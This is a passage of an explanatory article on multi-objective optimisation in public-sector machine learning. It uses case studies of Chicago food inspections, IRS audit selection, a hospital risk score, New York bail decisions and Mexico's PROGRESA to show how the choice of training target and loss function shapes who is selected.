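# Multi-objective optimisation in public-sector machine learning: what a single loss function leaves out

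## Loss functions, public aims and the Pareto front

Multi-objective optimisation is the branch of applied mathematics for choosing among options when several quantities matter and no option is best on all of them. Public agencies face such choices when they use machine learning (programs that fit patterns in past records) to decide which tax returns to audit, which kitchens to inspect or which jobseekers to help. A tax office wants revenue from its audits, but it also wants to leave honest taxpayers alone and to discourage cheating among people it will never audit. However, the program that ranks the returns is usually trained to minimise a single number.

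### From past records to an inspection

Chicago's health department has more than 16,000 food establishments to inspect and a limited number of inspectors. In 2015 data scientists working for the city used records to build a model for deciding which routine inspections should come first. *Fair Decision-Making for Food Inspections* (Singh, Shah and colleagues, 2021) later examined the model in detail.

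The builders used records of about 18,000 inspections over four years. Their target, the recorded outcome that the model has to predict, was whether the inspector cited a critical violation, the kind most likely to make customers ill. For each inspection they also had the restaurant's past violations, the temperature, local data on crime and sanitation, and a code for the inspector's group. They fitted a logistic regression, a formula that multiplies each of these facts by a weight, adds up the results and converts the sum into a probability.

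Fitting means searching for the weights that make a loss function as small as possible. For logistic regression the usual choice is the log loss. If *y* is 1 for an inspection with a critical violation and 0 for one without, and *p* is the predicted probability, then over *N* past inspections

L = −(1/N) Σ [ y log p + (1 − y) log(1 − p) ].

A restaurant with a violation adds 0.11 to the sum if the formula gave it a probability of 0.9, and 2.30 if the formula gave it 0.1. When the target is an amount, such as dollars of unpaid tax, a common choice is the mean squared error, which is the average squared gap between the predicted and recorded values. Peitz and Hotegni (2024) use it as their standard example in *Multi-objective Deep Learning*.

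The fitted formula gives each upcoming inspection a score, and the city sorts the inspections from highest score to lowest. The builders tested this on two months of inspections held out of the fitting. Ordering those inspections by score found critical violations an average of seven days sooner than the schedule inspectors had actually followed.

Chicago inspects each restaurant once or twice a year regardless of its ranking, so the ranking only decides when the inspection happens. Elsewhere, the ranking decides whether a property is inspected or a person is offered help at all. San Jose, California, has more than 4,500 properties with multiple housing units, which it inspects for problems ranging from pests to fire hazards. The city cannot inspect every unit every year, according to *An Empirical Comparison of Bias Reduction Methods on Real-World Problems* (2021). In *Empirical observation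 of negligible fairness-accuracy trade-offs in machine learning for public policy*, Rodolfa, Lamba and Ghani (2020) worked on a model for San Jose's inspection office and another for Johnson County, Kansas, where a mental-health outreach programme had room for 500 people in four months. They treat both as "top *k*" problems, which means selecting the *k* highest scores, where *k* is the selection budget.

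*On Prediction-Modelers and Decision-Makers* (2023) argues at length that a score has no effect on anyone until somebody attaches a decision rule to it. In *The Paradox of Prioritization in Public Sector Algorithms*, Moon and Guha (2026) compare two such rules for rationing a fixed number of places. Under strict ranking, everyone above the cutoff category gets a place, everyone below it gets nothing, and a lottery allocates the remaining places within the cutoff category. The alternative gives every category a fixed share of the places. They show that under strict ranking the ratio between two groups' chances of getting a place can grow without limit as places become scarcer, even though the rule treats everyone within a category alike.

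The size of the budget is also a policy choice, and it often matters more than the quality of the model. Fischer-Abaigar, Kern and Perdomo (2025), in *The Value of Prediction in Identifying the Worst-Off*, compared the two in a mathematical model and then on records of hundreds of thousands of German jobseekers. In the mathematical model, a small increase in the share of people screened finds at least as many of the worst-off as an equal increase in the share of variation explained, provided that the predictions explain between 15% and 85% of the variation in outcomes and the agency screens no more people than it is looking for. They assume that screening someone who turns out not to need help does no harm, which is reasonable for an offer of job counselling but much less so for a tax audit.

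### Counting hits and misses

A hypothetical city has 1,000 apartment buildings, 80 of which have a serious violation. It can afford 100 inspections, so it inspects the 100 buildings with the highest scores.

| | Serious violation | No serious violation | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Inspected | 40 | 60 | 100 |
| Not inspected | 40 | 860 | 900 |
| Total | 80 | 920 | 1,000 |

Precision is the share of selected cases that are true cases, here 40 of 100, or 40%. Recall is the share of all true cases that are selected, here 40 of 80, or 50%. Accuracy is the share of all buildings classified correctly, here 90%. That is less impressive than it sounds, because a city that inspected nothing would be right about 920 of the 1,000 buildings, or 92%.

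With the budget fixed, the three measures move together. As Rodolfa and colleagues point out, for a given *k* and a given set of cases, precision determines the other two. A model that led inspectors to 38 violations instead of 40 would have a precision of 38%, a recall of 47.5% and an accuracy of 89.6%. An agency that reports all three has still measured only one thing. (It may also have trouble filling in the table. Nobody knows about the 40 missed violations unless inspectors also visit some buildings with low scores.)

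Scores are calibrated when they match observed frequencies, so that 30% of the buildings scored 0.3 have a serious violation. Calibration is not necessary for ranking. Halving every score would leave the same 100 buildings at the top, with the same precision and recall, but would make calibrated scores wrong. A model that gives every building 0.08, the citywide rate of serious violations, is calibrated but does not help officials choose which buildings to inspect. Calibration matters when officials weigh the chance of a violation against something else, such as the cost of a visit.

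### What the loss leaves out

The log loss adds up one term per building, and each term depends only on that building's score and its recorded outcome. Mitchell, Potash and colleagues (2018) observe in *Prediction-Based Decisions and Fairness* that evaluations of this sort assume decisions can be judged separately, symmetrically and simultaneously. All three assumptions cause problems for a housing office. A sum over separate buildings has no term for how inspections spread across the city. Symmetry means that a blocked fire exit counts the same in a tower of 200 flats as in a house of three. And because the sum covers one batch of past cases, it leaves out deterrence. Landlords who work out that inspectors never visit buildings like theirs may put off repairs, and Mitchell and colleagues note that this kind of response can make decisions based on prediction backfire.

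The loss function reflects the aim of sparing people needless attention slightly better. A high score for a clean building raises the loss, but the formula doesn't account for how much the visit burdens the person inspected. That burden varies a great deal. A restaurant may lose part of a morning, while a low-income taxpayer under audit may wait months for a refund they need for rent. *Algorithmic Fairness and Vertical Equity* (Black, Elzayn et al., 2022) lists a lower burden on taxpayers among the aims that the US Internal Revenue Service has to balance when choosing audits, along with revenue, deterrence and fewer improper payments.

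In Chicago, the fitting worked as designed, but the loss function unintentionally left out the aim of fair reach. The strictest group of inspectors cited critical violations in 41% of its inspections and the most lenient in 2.5%. Singh and colleagues compared restaurants that more than one group had visited and found that the inspectors accounted for the difference. The inspector's group therefore strongly predicts the *recorded* outcome, and including it in the formula lowers the log loss. The strictest group worked mainly in the north and centre of the city, so sorting by score moved inspections in those districts earlier. In two of the city's nine regions, critical violations were found at least ten days later than the city average.

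An aim is anything the agency wants from its decisions, whether or not anyone measures it, such as San Jose's wish for its tenants to be safe. An objective is a measured quantity that stands for an aim and that the agency tries to maximise or minimise, such as the number of serious violations found. A constraint is a limit that every option must respect, such as 100 inspections, and staying further inside the limit does not make an option better. The same aim can be written as an objective or as a constraint. *Scaling the Queue* (2026), which models complaints to New York City's buildings department, treats equitable coverage as an objective alongside throughput and cost. A city could instead require a minimum number of inspections in each district and maximise throughput subject to that. Deterrence is harder to write in either form, because nobody can count the violations that landlords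 decided not to commit.

### Dominance and the front

Suppose the invented city now compares three models. Each gets 100 inspections, and the two objectives are the number of serious violations found in total and the number found in poor districts.

| Model | Serious violations found | In poor districts | Elsewhere |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 40 | 10 | 30 |
| B | 38 | 18 | 20 |
| C | 35 | 15 | 20 |

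B does better than C on both objectives, so a city that cares only about these two has no reason to pick C, whatever it thinks about poor districts. B is said to dominate C. For objectives f₁, …, f_K that the agency wants to maximise, option *x* dominates option *y* when f_k(x) ≥ f_k(y) for every *k* and f_k(x) > f_k(y) for at least one. The Pareto front is the set of objective values of all options that no other option dominates. Here it consists of (40, 10) and (38, 18), and with three models it could have at most three points. Peitz and Hotegni note that where the options vary smoothly, the front is a line for two objectives and a surface for three, and that it is a single point where the objectives do not conflict.

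Neither A nor B dominates the other. Moving from A to B gives up ten violations outside the poor districts and gains eight inside them. More data would make these counts more reliable, but it would not settle whether the swap is worth making. It is worth making for anyone who values a violation found in a poor district at more than 1.25 times one found elsewhere. An official who picks A because 40 is more than 38 has in effect set that ratio at 1, perhaps without noticing that there was a ratio to set. (A weighted sum, which multiplies each objective by a fixed weight before adding, would at least put the ratio on paper.)

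The front depends on what the agency chose to count. If C had needed only 70 visits to find its 35 violations, it would still be dominated as long as money entered only as a constraint, because all three models respect the limit of 100. If lower spending were a third objective, C would be back on the front. *Actionable Organizational States and Decision Complexity* (2026) makes the same point about management plans in general. A hard budget plays a different role from a preference for spending less, and a front that omits cost can discard the plan managers would have preferred once they knew what each one cost. The front depends equally on which options anyone tried. A fourth model with 41 violations, 19 of them in poor districts, would dominate both A and B.

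Those options include decision rules as well as models. *First-See-Then-Design* (2026) defines its front over decision policies built on a score, and the Chicago case supports this choice. Singh and colleagues plotted inspection schedules on two objectives, the average time to detect a critical violation and the differences in that time between groups. The city's original schedule was the most equal and the slowest. They then retrained the model with four methods meant to make it fairer, but across regions every new schedule was far from the front. Two simpler changes, which left the fitted model alone, did better. One blanked out the inspector's group when computing scores, and the other kept each group's daily number of inspections and sorted only within the group. Both produced schedules on or near the front, and the researchers did not consider either clearly better.

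The idea behind the Pareto front comes from economics. Ehrgott (2012), in *Vilfredo Pareto and Multi-objective Optimization*, traces it to a 1906 passage in which Pareto, an Italian engineer turned economist, described a state of the economy from which no small move can benefit everybody. Tjalling Koopmans, and Harold Kuhn and Albert Tucker, introduced the same idea to operations research in 1951 without mentioning Pareto, whose name reached the optimisation journals only around 1970. By then planners had practical tools such as goal programming, and Steuer and Zionts, in *Short MCDM History*, record an international conference on decisions with multiple criteria in 1972. Machine learning researchers first tried multi-objective methods only in the mid-1990s, and Jin (2006), *Multi-Objective Machine Learning*, collected work in the field. Jin and Sendhoff (2008), in *Pareto-Based Multiobjective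 Machine Learning*, called learning "inherently" multi-objective and attributed the delay to algorithms that could handle only a single number.

Applied to government, the idea implies a testable claim that an agency optimising one number makes a policy choice without showing it. In *Bridging the gap*, Fischer-Abaigar, Kern and colleagues make a similar argument. They say that the choice of prediction target is often a policy choice, and that developers should not make it alone. The claim would be false wherever one model is best on every objective, because the agency would have nothing to choose. It would also be much weaker where officials openly state how much each aim is worth and apply those values to calibrated scores afterwards, because the loss function would then supply only the probabilities.

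## How the training target changed who was audited: US tax data

An agency makes a policy choice by optimising one number if optimising a different one would substantially change its decisions. Tax audits are a good place to test this because the IRS audits some returns at random, so researchers can test selection rules on returns whose errors they already know. Black and colleagues did this with anonymised IRS records from 2010 to 2014.

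The study's main dataset contains about 71,900 returns from the National Research Program, in which IRS examiners check a stratified random sample of returns line by line. Ordinary audits would have made poor training data because the IRS aims them at returns it already suspects.

The random audits showed that the share of people who understate their tax by more than $200 rises with income, and that the average understatement is largest in the top tenth. In its ordinary audits after 2010, however, the IRS audited people in the second to fourth tenths of reported income, from about $6,700 to $26,000, at a higher rate than any group above them.

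Black and colleagues treat this mismatch as a question of vertical equity, which means treating people in different circumstances appropriately differently, where what counts as appropriate is a value judgement. They mostly assess it by whether the audit rate rises with income and how closely the audits match those of an imaginary "oracle" that knows exactly how much each person underpaid. They grant that a full analysis, including deterrence and the burden of an audit on the taxpayer, might not support an audit rate that rises steadily with income.

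### Nine models with the same number of audits

Each model scored the quarter of the returns held out of training. For each model, the researchers then selected the top 0.644%, the average share of taxpayers the IRS audited in those years. Nationwide, that rate amounts to 1,125,000 audits a year.

The classifiers were trained to predict whether a return understates tax by more than $200, and the regressions to predict the understated amount in dollars. The models were of three types. Linear discriminant analysis (LDA), which approximates the IRS's historical method, scores a return with a weighted sum of its entries, much as logistic regression does. A random forest averages the predictions of many decision trees. Gradient boosting adds trees one at a time, each correcting the errors of the trees before it.

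Four of the random forests also had a fairness constraint across ten income groups. One constraint requires equal audit rates. Another requires that people who underpaid have the same chance of an audit in every group (equal true positive rates), and a stricter version also requires this for people who did not underpay (equalised odds). The "monotone" model must audit each group at least as often as the group below it.

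| Model | Target | Revenue ($ billion) | No-change rate | Cost to the IRS ($ billion) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Oracle | True amount | 29.40 | 0.0% | 0.33 |
| LDA | Any error over $200 | 6.07 | 12.8% | 0.21 |
| Random forest | Any error over $200 | 3.05 | 3.5% | 0.08 |
| Gradient boosting | Any error over $200 | 4.05 | 4.2% | 0.08 |
| Random forest, equal audit rates | Any error over $200 | 2.75 | 8.0% | 0.07 |
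| Random forest, equal true positive rates | Any error over $200 | 0.69 | 12.4% | 0.15 |
| Random forest, equalised odds | Any error over $200 | 0.53 | 13.6% | 0.15 |
| Random forest, monotone | Any error over $200 | 3.00 | 4.0% | 0.10 |
| Random forest | Dollars understated | 10.22 | 23.3% | 0.50 |
| Gradient boosting | Dollars understated | 10.20 | 20.0% | 0.50 |

Revenue here is the understated tax that the audits would find, and cost covers only examiners' time. Both are yearly national estimates in 2014 dollars.

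An official who looked only at the no-change rate would pick the random forest classifier. About 39,000 of its 1,125,000 audits would find nothing substantial, against 144,000 for LDA. But it would raise half as much money as LDA and audit nobody in the top fifth of incomes, whereas LDA's audit rate rises roughly with income. Random forest regression would raise more than three times as much as the classifier and shift audits strongly towards high incomes, but about 262,000 of its audits would be of people who owed little or nothing more.

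### The chance of an error and its size

The two targets give different rankings because of what each loss function rewards. Write δ for the amount by which a return understates tax and *x* for what the IRS can see on it. The log loss is smallest, on average, when the prediction equals the probability of an error:

p(x) = Pr(δ > $200 | x).

The mean squared error is smallest when the prediction equals the expected amount:

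μ(x) = E[δ | x] ≈ p(x) · s(x),

where *s(x)* is the average size of an error on returns like this one, when there is an error. (The equation is approximate because it leaves out errors below $200 and people who overpaid.) Ranking by *p* and ranking by *μ* pick the same returns if *s* is the same for everybody, or if likelier errors are also larger. If the likeliest errors are small, the lists come apart.

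The random forest classifier is very good at finding errors, but the table suggests that those errors are small. Dividing revenue by the number of audits gives about $2,700 per audit for the classifier and $9,100 for the regression. Per audit that finds an error, the figures are roughly $2,800 and $11,800.

Black and colleagues suggest that errors on high-income returns may be harder to predict. If so, a classifier will rank a lower-income return with a near-certain small error above a high-income return with a probable large one. This may also explain why LDA, the cruder classifier, raises more money. The chance of an error rises with income, and LDA's weighted sum can follow that trend but is bad at isolating small groups of returns where an error is almost certain, which a random forest does well.

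The training target matters more here than whether the model is called a classifier or a regression. When the researchers retrained the random forest classifier to predict only errors above $10,000, its revenue rose to about $10.1 billion, close to the regression's, and its audits went almost exclusively to high-income taxpayers. A $5,000 threshold instead made the focus on low incomes worse. The $10,000 version had a no-change rate of 64.1%, but this is hard to compare with the rates in the table because the paper's formula would count an audit that finds $9,000 as "no change" under that threshold.

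### Filtering the table by hand

Suppose the IRS cared about two objectives, high revenue and a low no-change rate. Leaving out the oracle, which nobody can build, five models are on the Pareto front: the random forest and gradient boosting classifiers, LDA, and the two regressions. No weighted sum of the two objectives would rank LDA first, because it lies in a non-convex part of the front. The plain random forest classifier dominates all four fairness-constrained models, with more revenue than any of them and a lower no-change rate.

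Some moves along the front add little revenue and many fruitless audits. Switching from the gradient boosting regression to the random forest regression raises $20 million more but adds about 37,000 fruitless audits, which is around $540 in extra revenue for each one. Few officials would want that trade, and the gain may not be real. When the researchers retrained LDA on a smaller sample, its revenue changed by far more than $20 million, from $6.07 billion to $6.61 billion, and its no-change rate went from 12.8% to 16.0%.

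The monotone model loses narrowly, by $50 million and half a percentage point. It returns to the Pareto front if an audit rate that rises with income counts as a third objective, because the only model that beats it on the other two objectives audits nobody in the top fifth. However, it provides only the minimum vertical equity the constraint allows. It audits every income decile from the fourth upwards at the same rate, and concentrates on the fourth as far as it can. Both regressions come much closer to the oracle's pattern without any constraint.

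The other three constrained models stay dominated, since the monotone model beats them on all three objectives. They fail because the training method imposed fairness on predictions for everybody, while the audit budget covers only the top 0.644% of scores. The model built for equal audit rates flagged between 35% and 37% of people in every income group, but that equality did not carry over to the top of the list. In the held-out data, it selected practically nobody with an income above $47,000. These rows mostly show the effect of applying the constraint to the wrong set of predictions, so they are weak evidence about the trade-offs fairness requires in general.

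The front also depends on how the agency measures vertical equity. If the third objective is overlap with the oracle's audits, the equal-audit-rates model returns to the front as well, because its overlap is 8% and the plain random forest classifier's is close to zero. It also returns if the third objective is cost, because it is the cheapest model in the table by $10 million.

### When the budget is in dollars

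So far the budget has been a number of audits, but an agency's budget is usually money, and audits vary greatly in cost. The IRS examines many low-income returns by letter, while complicated returns need an experienced examiner and often a meeting. Black and colleagues estimated costs from examiners' recorded hours and pay, and found that audits of taxpayers in the top tenth of incomes may cost up to 41 times as much as the cheapest audits.

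They then set a budget of $125 million, their estimate of what the IRS spent per year on examiners' time. To get the most revenue from a fixed budget, the agency should select returns in order of expected revenue per dollar of audit cost and stop when the money runs out. Under this rule, almost all audits went to people with low incomes whichever model supplied the scores, even the regression, which had favoured auditing people with high incomes when the number of audits was fixed.

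| Scores from | Revenue, ranked by return on investment | Revenue, ranked by score alone |
|---|---|---|
| LDA | $18.8 billion | $2.3 billion |
| Random forest classifier | $19.0 billion | $3.7 billion |
| Random forest regression | $21.1 billion | $2.2 billion |

The right-hand column shows that the regression's earlier advantage depended on a larger budget. The audits it selected in the main table cost $500 million. With a quarter of that, $125 million, the money runs out after relatively few expensive audits, and the regression raises less than the classifier.

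If revenue and cost were the only objectives, the return-on-investment rule in the left-hand column would dominate both regressions in the main table, and the IRS would discard the two models whose audits best track unpaid tax as income rises. But the column's revenue figures are probably too high, because the researchers took the errors from line-by-line research audits and the costs from ordinary audits, many of them done by letter. The calculation therefore assumes that a letter finds everything a thorough examination would. The low cost also partly reflects the IRS's policy of auditing poorer people by post and treating a failure to reply as an admission. One study that Black and colleagues cite found that up to 75% of letter audits of a credit for low earners ended in a finding of noncompliance because the taxpayer did not reply, the mail was undeliverable or the response was insufficient.

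These results describe the IRS only to a limited extent. The researchers didn't have the agency's actual models or its full selection procedure, which also includes fixed rules and tips. They could not measure what audits cost taxpayers, and earlier work suggests that even the research audits miss some evasion at the top of the income distribution. The returns are also more than a decade old. The comparison between targets is more reliable than any single dollar figure because the researchers applied every model to the same returns.

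### Which errors to look for

Black and colleagues did not separate unreported income from wrongly claimed credits. In *Measuring and Mitigating Racial Disparities in Tax Audits*, Elzayn, Smith and colleagues (2025) estimated that the IRS audited Black taxpayers at 2.9 to 4.7 times the rate of other taxpayers, and traced much of the gap to which of these two kinds of error the agency had chosen to pursue.

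"Measuring and Mitigating Racial Disparities in Tax Audits" uses about 148 million returns for tax year 2014 and 780,000 audits. The IRS does not record race, so the paper estimates the probability that each filer was Black from first name, surname and neighbourhood. It then calculates the gap in audit rates between Black and other taxpayers in two ways. Weighting each return by that probability gives rates of 1.24% for Black taxpayers and 0.43% for others, a gap of 0.81 percentage points. Regressing audits on the probability gives a gap of 1.34 points. Voter records from North Carolina, which include self-reported race, indicate that the first method understates the gap and the second overstates it, so the true gap should lie between the two estimates. Other years from 2010 to 2018 gave similar results.

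Most of the racial gap in audit rates comes from audits of people who claim the Earned Income Tax Credit (EITC), which the government pays to low- and middle-income workers even when it exceeds the tax they owe. Black taxpayers claim it more often, but that explains only about a fifth of the gap. Among claimants, the IRS audited Black taxpayers at 2.9 to 4.4 times the rate of others. Software selects most of these returns for audit and does not use race as an input.

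Elzayn and colleagues compared training targets using randomly audited returns that claimed the Earned Income Tax Credit, always selecting 1.45% of claimants, the actual audit rate. One random forest predicted the dollars of over-claimed refundable credits. Another predicted total underreporting, which also includes tax on unreported income. For each target, they also ran an oracle, which ranked claimants by the true amount instead of a prediction.

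| How returns are selected | Black claimants audited | Other claimants audited | Average underpaid tax per audited return |
|---|---|---|---|
| IRS selection, tax year 2014 | 3.00% | 1.04% | – |
| Predicted credit over-claims | 2.84% | 1.09% | $5,952 |
| True credit over-claims | 2.31% | 1.23% | $9,595 |
| Predicted total underreporting | 0.45% | 1.71% | $10,164 |
| True total underreporting | 0.74% | 1.63% | $22,578 |

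Predicting credit over-claims comes close to reproducing the IRS's audit rates. This evidence is indirect because the agency keeps its models secret, but it fits public documents that describe the main selection program, the Dependent Database, as a tool for finding people who are not eligible for credits. The target does not explain the whole gap, which is about 1.1 points under the oracle for credits and nearly 2 under the IRS's selection. Uneven prediction errors may account for some of the rest. For example, the birth records the IRS uses to check who can claim a child more often omit the father when the person claiming the child is Black.

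The gap reverses because Black claimants and other claimants tend to make different mistakes. An estimated 26.6% of Black claimants' returns wrongly claimed a dependent, against 16.3% of other claimants' returns. The paper points to differences in marriage rates and to rules that stop people from claiming an unmarried partner's child. Such a mistake can cost the government no more than the credits are worth, and the largest possible EITC in 2014 was $6,143. Hidden business income has no such limit, and the claimants who hid the most were disproportionately not Black, so a model that targets total underreporting selects them first.

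Changing the target would reverse the gap in audit rates, with non-Black claimants audited at nearly four times the rate of Black claimants. Equalising the rates would require something between the two targets. Elzayn and colleagues recommend only that the IRS reorient selection "at least in part" towards total underreporting.

The new target does well on the other objectives except cost. It finds 70% more underpaid tax per audit than the credit target, and about nine in ten audits find some underpayment under either target. But the share of audited returns with substantial business income rises from 3% to 93%, and these returns cost the IRS an average of $369.70 each to audit, compared with $23.09 for other EITC returns. On these figures, the average audit would cost about $310 more and find about $4,200 more. The switch is therefore well worth the extra cost for an agency that can pay for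 the same number of audits, but not for one with a fixed budget, because each dollar spent finds roughly $180 of underpaid tax under the credit target and $30 under the new one. The $125 million experiment showed the same conflict.

Elzayn and colleagues acknowledge that their simulations leave out deterrence and other aims, and that audits by letter may not be able to check every kind of error. They also compared only Black taxpayers with everyone else, so their results provide little evidence about other racial and ethnic groups.

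### What the IRS has changed since

The IRS accepted that the disparity existed. In *Prepared Remarks* (Werfel, 2023), its commissioner announced that from October 2023 the agency would carry out far fewer letter audits of refundable credits, update its risk scores and test two alternative selection methods. He added that the IRS would not use estimates of race to select anyone for audit.

How the IRS judged its models was also part of the problem. *Tax Enforcement* (2024), a report by the US Government Accountability Office (GAO), identifies the no-change rate as the main measure of the Dependent Database's performance. In calculating it, the IRS counted an audit as a success if the taxpayer never replied, and IRS research had found that Black taxpayers were less likely to reply. A model can therefore score well by selecting people who don't answer letters, whether or not they owe anything.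 Black and colleagues' no-change rates are a better guide because they come from research audits. GAO recommended excluding audits with no reply from the calculation and adding other performance measures, and the IRS agreed.

New EITC audits then fell by 53%, from 183,607 in fiscal year 2023 to 86,521 in 2024, according to the Treasury Inspector General for Tax Administration (TIGTA). TIGTA's *The IRS Reduced Earned Income Tax Credit Examinations in Fiscal Year 2024* (2025) also reports that an updated scoring model largely replaced the old one in 2024, and it describes two pilots. One uses machine learning as an alternative to the Dependent Database for finding ineligible claims. The other, which began in August 2024, selects credit claimants by their business expenses. The IRS designed it to explore Elzayn and colleagues' finding about total underreporting.

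Fewer audits should narrow the overall racial gap even if the agency keeps selecting people the same way, so the drop is weak evidence that the new models are fairer. In May 2025 the IRS considered it too early to report whether they were. It agreed to monitor the demographics of its audits every year but had no numerical goal for reducing the disparity. TIGTA argued that without a goal, the agency could not tell whether its changes had worked.

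GAO's *Artificial Intelligence* (2026) reports that later laws took back or blocked about two-thirds of the $79.4 billion Congress gave the IRS in 2022, and that the agency's research division lost 63 employees who had worked on AI. The IRS still listed 126 uses of AI in June 2025, up from 10 in 2022, and plans more. By May 2026 it had lost nearly a third of its audit staff, according to Money (2026).

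These cuts make the more expensive target harder to adopt. A model that finds hidden business income is of limited use without examiners to follow up its findings. The Congressional Research Service's *Distribution of IRS Audits by Income and Race* notes that the IRS has previously said tight resources forced it towards simple, cheap audits, such as letters to EITC claimants. If the IRS responds to the latest cuts in the same way, audits could shift back towards low-income taxpayers even with a better model.

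## Proxies and omitted aims in health care, bail and aid

A training target can measure its intended aim poorly, or it can measure one aim well and leave out others. The tax-audit targets had both problems, because over-claimed credits are only part of unpaid tax and neither target reflected what an audit costs. Studies of health care, bail and cash aid make it easier to tell the two problems apart.

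### Predicting cost to find the sick

Many US health systems run care management programmes that give extra help to patients with complex needs. Places are scarce, so they buy software that scores patients by risk. Obermeyer, Powers and colleagues (2019), in *Dissecting racial bias in an algorithm*, studied one widely used product at a large academic hospital. The software used a patient's records from one year to predict the cost of their care in the next. The hospital automatically identified everyone with a score in the top 3% as a candidate for its programme.

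The researchers had data on 6,079 Black and 43,539 White patients, including diagnoses and test results that showed how ill each patient was in the year the software was predicting. They compared Black and White patients with the same score. In the talk *Two Stories of Race and Algorithms*, Mullainathan, one of the researchers, reports that the scores were well calibrated for cost, the software's target, in both groups. But at the cutoff for automatic enrolment, Black patients had 28% more chronic illnesses than White patients.

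Both findings can be true because cost depends on access to care as well as on illness. Much as with tax errors,

E[cost | x] ≈ h(x) · s(x),

where *h(x)* is the expected number of chronic illnesses and *s(x)* is the spending per illness. Ranking by cost finds the sickest patients only if *s* is about the same for everybody. If two groups cost the same and one has 28% more illnesses, the health system is spending about 22% less per illness on that group.

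Obermeyer and colleagues ran a simulation to show how much this mattered. They replaced healthier White patients above the cutoff with sicker Black patients below it until the patients at the margin were equally ill. The Black share of selected patients rose from 17.7% to 46.5%. (Mullainathan's slides give 36.1% for the same exercise.) The simulation used patients' actual illnesses, which no model has in advance, and swapped patients specifically to close the gap. No retrained model produced the 46.5%, although commentators sometimes present it as the effect of a better target, as Ragnedda and Ruiu (2026) do in *AI Audits Need a Power Test, Not Just a Fairness Score*.

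To test alternative targets, researchers trained three models on the same data to predict total cost, avoidable cost (from emergency visits and hospital stays) and the number of active chronic illnesses. Black patients made up 14.1% of the patients with the top 3% of scores under the total-cost model and 26.7% under the illness model.

This improvement did little harm to the other objectives. Watson-Daniels, Barocas and colleagues (2023), in *Multi-Target Multiplicity*, repeated the test on a partly synthetic version of the data. Across the targets they used, the top 3% of patients' shares of all costs and all illnesses varied by no more than about five percentage points, while the Black share of those patients varied by more than ten points.

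The software's manufacturer confirmed the bias on its own data from more than 3.5 million patients, according to Chicago Booth's *How Some Experiments Use Emails to Control for Systemic Bias*. It then worked with the researchers on a target that combined cost with illness. Chicago Booth reports that this cut one measure of the bias by 86%, while Public Health Post's *Race and Algorithms* puts the reduction at 84%.

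In *On the Inequity of Predicting A While Hoping for B*, Mullainathan and Obermeyer (2021) argue that models trained on mismeasured proxies can reproduce racial bias on a large scale, and that this bias is harder to detect than other kinds. (The title adapts Steven Kerr's 1975 article on managers who reward A while hoping for B.) This may be because auditors normally compare a model's scores with the outcome it was trained to predict, which would have revealed nothing wrong in the hospital case.

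Policing models have a similar problem because they learn from incomplete crime records. *How crime data incompleteness shapes ethnic disparities in predictive policing* cites a simulation in which losing less than 10% of the data could bias estimates of racial disparities in sentencing if the losses were not random. Ragnedda and Ruiu want every audit to name who chose the objective, which alternatives they considered and why the proxy represents the social goal. Under that rule, someone auditing the hospital's software would have had to justify using cost as the proxy.

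### Bail and omitted payoff bias

In bail hearings, US judges decide whether a defendant goes home or waits for trial in jail. Kleinberg, Lakkaraju and colleagues (2018), in *Human Decisions and Machine Predictions*, used records of about 758,000 defendants arrested in New York City between 2008 and 2013. Their main target was whether a released defendant failed to appear in court, which is the risk judges are meant to consider under New York law. Courts record missed hearings directly, so this target measures that risk far better than hospital bills measure illness.

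Nobody knows what jailed defendants would have done if released. Because cases reach judges more or less at random, the researchers could start with the people whom the most lenient judges had released. They let the model jail the riskiest of these until its jailing rate matched that of stricter judges, then compared the results. This method requires outcomes only for people whom a judge released.

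They also simulated a policy for the whole city, assuming that jailed defendants would have behaved like released ones with similar records. Ranking defendants by predicted risk could have reduced failures to appear by up to 24.7% with the same number of people in jail, or reduced jailing by up to 41.9% with no more failures to appear.

These figures would be misleading if judges also had other aims. Suppose a judge jails a defendant who would have come to court but has a history of violence. That decision looks like a mistake in a count of missed hearings. Kleinberg and colleagues call this problem omitted payoff bias. A model can seem better than a judge because the comparison counts only what the model predicts, while the judge has other concerns too.

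They checked for this bias by measuring some of the omitted aims. Their rule reduced every category of crime they examined, including violent crime. Without a racial constraint, it slightly raised the share of Black and Hispanic people among those jailed. When they required equal release rates across racial groups, failures to appear still fell by about 23%. The constraint reduced the gain so little partly because it applied to the final decisions, unlike the constraints in the tax study.

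The constrained rule outperforms the judges on both missed hearings and racial disparity. This is good evidence that optimising a single target can do little harm when the omitted objectives mostly improve along with it. But outperforming the judges is a low standard. Many rules may do so on both measures, and the study doesn't establish which of them a city should prefer. It also can't check the rule against aims that nobody recorded.

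### When several targets are defensible

One of the hospital's possible targets was plainly worse than another, but often there is no such ranking. An employer hiring salespeople could predict how much candidates will sell, how well they will work with colleagues, or whether customers will enjoy dealing with them. A tool that Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, uses to prioritise homeless people for housing adds up predictions of three outcomes within a year: inpatient mental health care, a jail booking, and four or more emergency room visits.

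Watson-Daniels and colleagues measure how much the choice matters to individuals. They train one model per target, put the predictions on a common scale and combine them as

ŷ(x) = Σ αₖ ŷₖ(x), with αₖ ≥ 0 and Σ αₖ = 1.

For each person, they then calculate the best and worst rank that any choice of weights α can produce. A case is ambiguous if the person would be selected under some weights but not others. They call this dependence on the choice of target "multi-target multiplicity".

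On the hospital data, choosing among reasonable targets affected more patients than choosing among reasonable models. With the three targets from the original study, nearly 5% of patients were ambiguous, a large share for a programme that takes only 3%. When the researchers instead kept one target and allowed any model that fitted it almost as well as the best one, the outcome changed in only 1% to 2% of cases. By the paper's formulas, the 5% is a share of all patients and the 1% to 2% is a share of those selected, so the real gap is probably wider.

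Some patients are selected under every set of weights, and they made up more than half of those selected when the programme had room for the top 10%. A hospital can defend selecting them without deciding which target is right. Who gets the remaining places depends on how the hospital weighs cost against illness.

### Working backwards from an aid programme

Officials rarely write down such weights, but economists can sometimes infer them from who received help. In *What Do Policies Value?*, Björkegren, Blumenstock and Knight (2025) do this for PROGRESA, a Mexican programme. Starting in 1997, it paid poor households about 197 pesos ($20) a month if they attended school and medical appointments.

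PROGRESA selected households with a single-target model. Officials classed each household as poor or not poor by its income per person, then used discriminant analysis to approximate that classification from characteristics such as family structure, language and housing. Yet policy documents listed three aims for the programme: reducing poverty, improving children's health and improving their schooling.

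The researchers first estimated how much each household would gain. They could do this because officials had randomly chosen 320 of 506 villages to start in 1998, while the other 186 waited until 2000. They compared the two groups and let the effect vary with household characteristics. On average the programme raised consumption by about 16% and reduced sick days among young children, but hardly changed school attendance. Consumption rose more in Indigenous households than in others.

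The second step is to find the values that would justify the actual ranking. The researchers write the social gain from paying household *i* as

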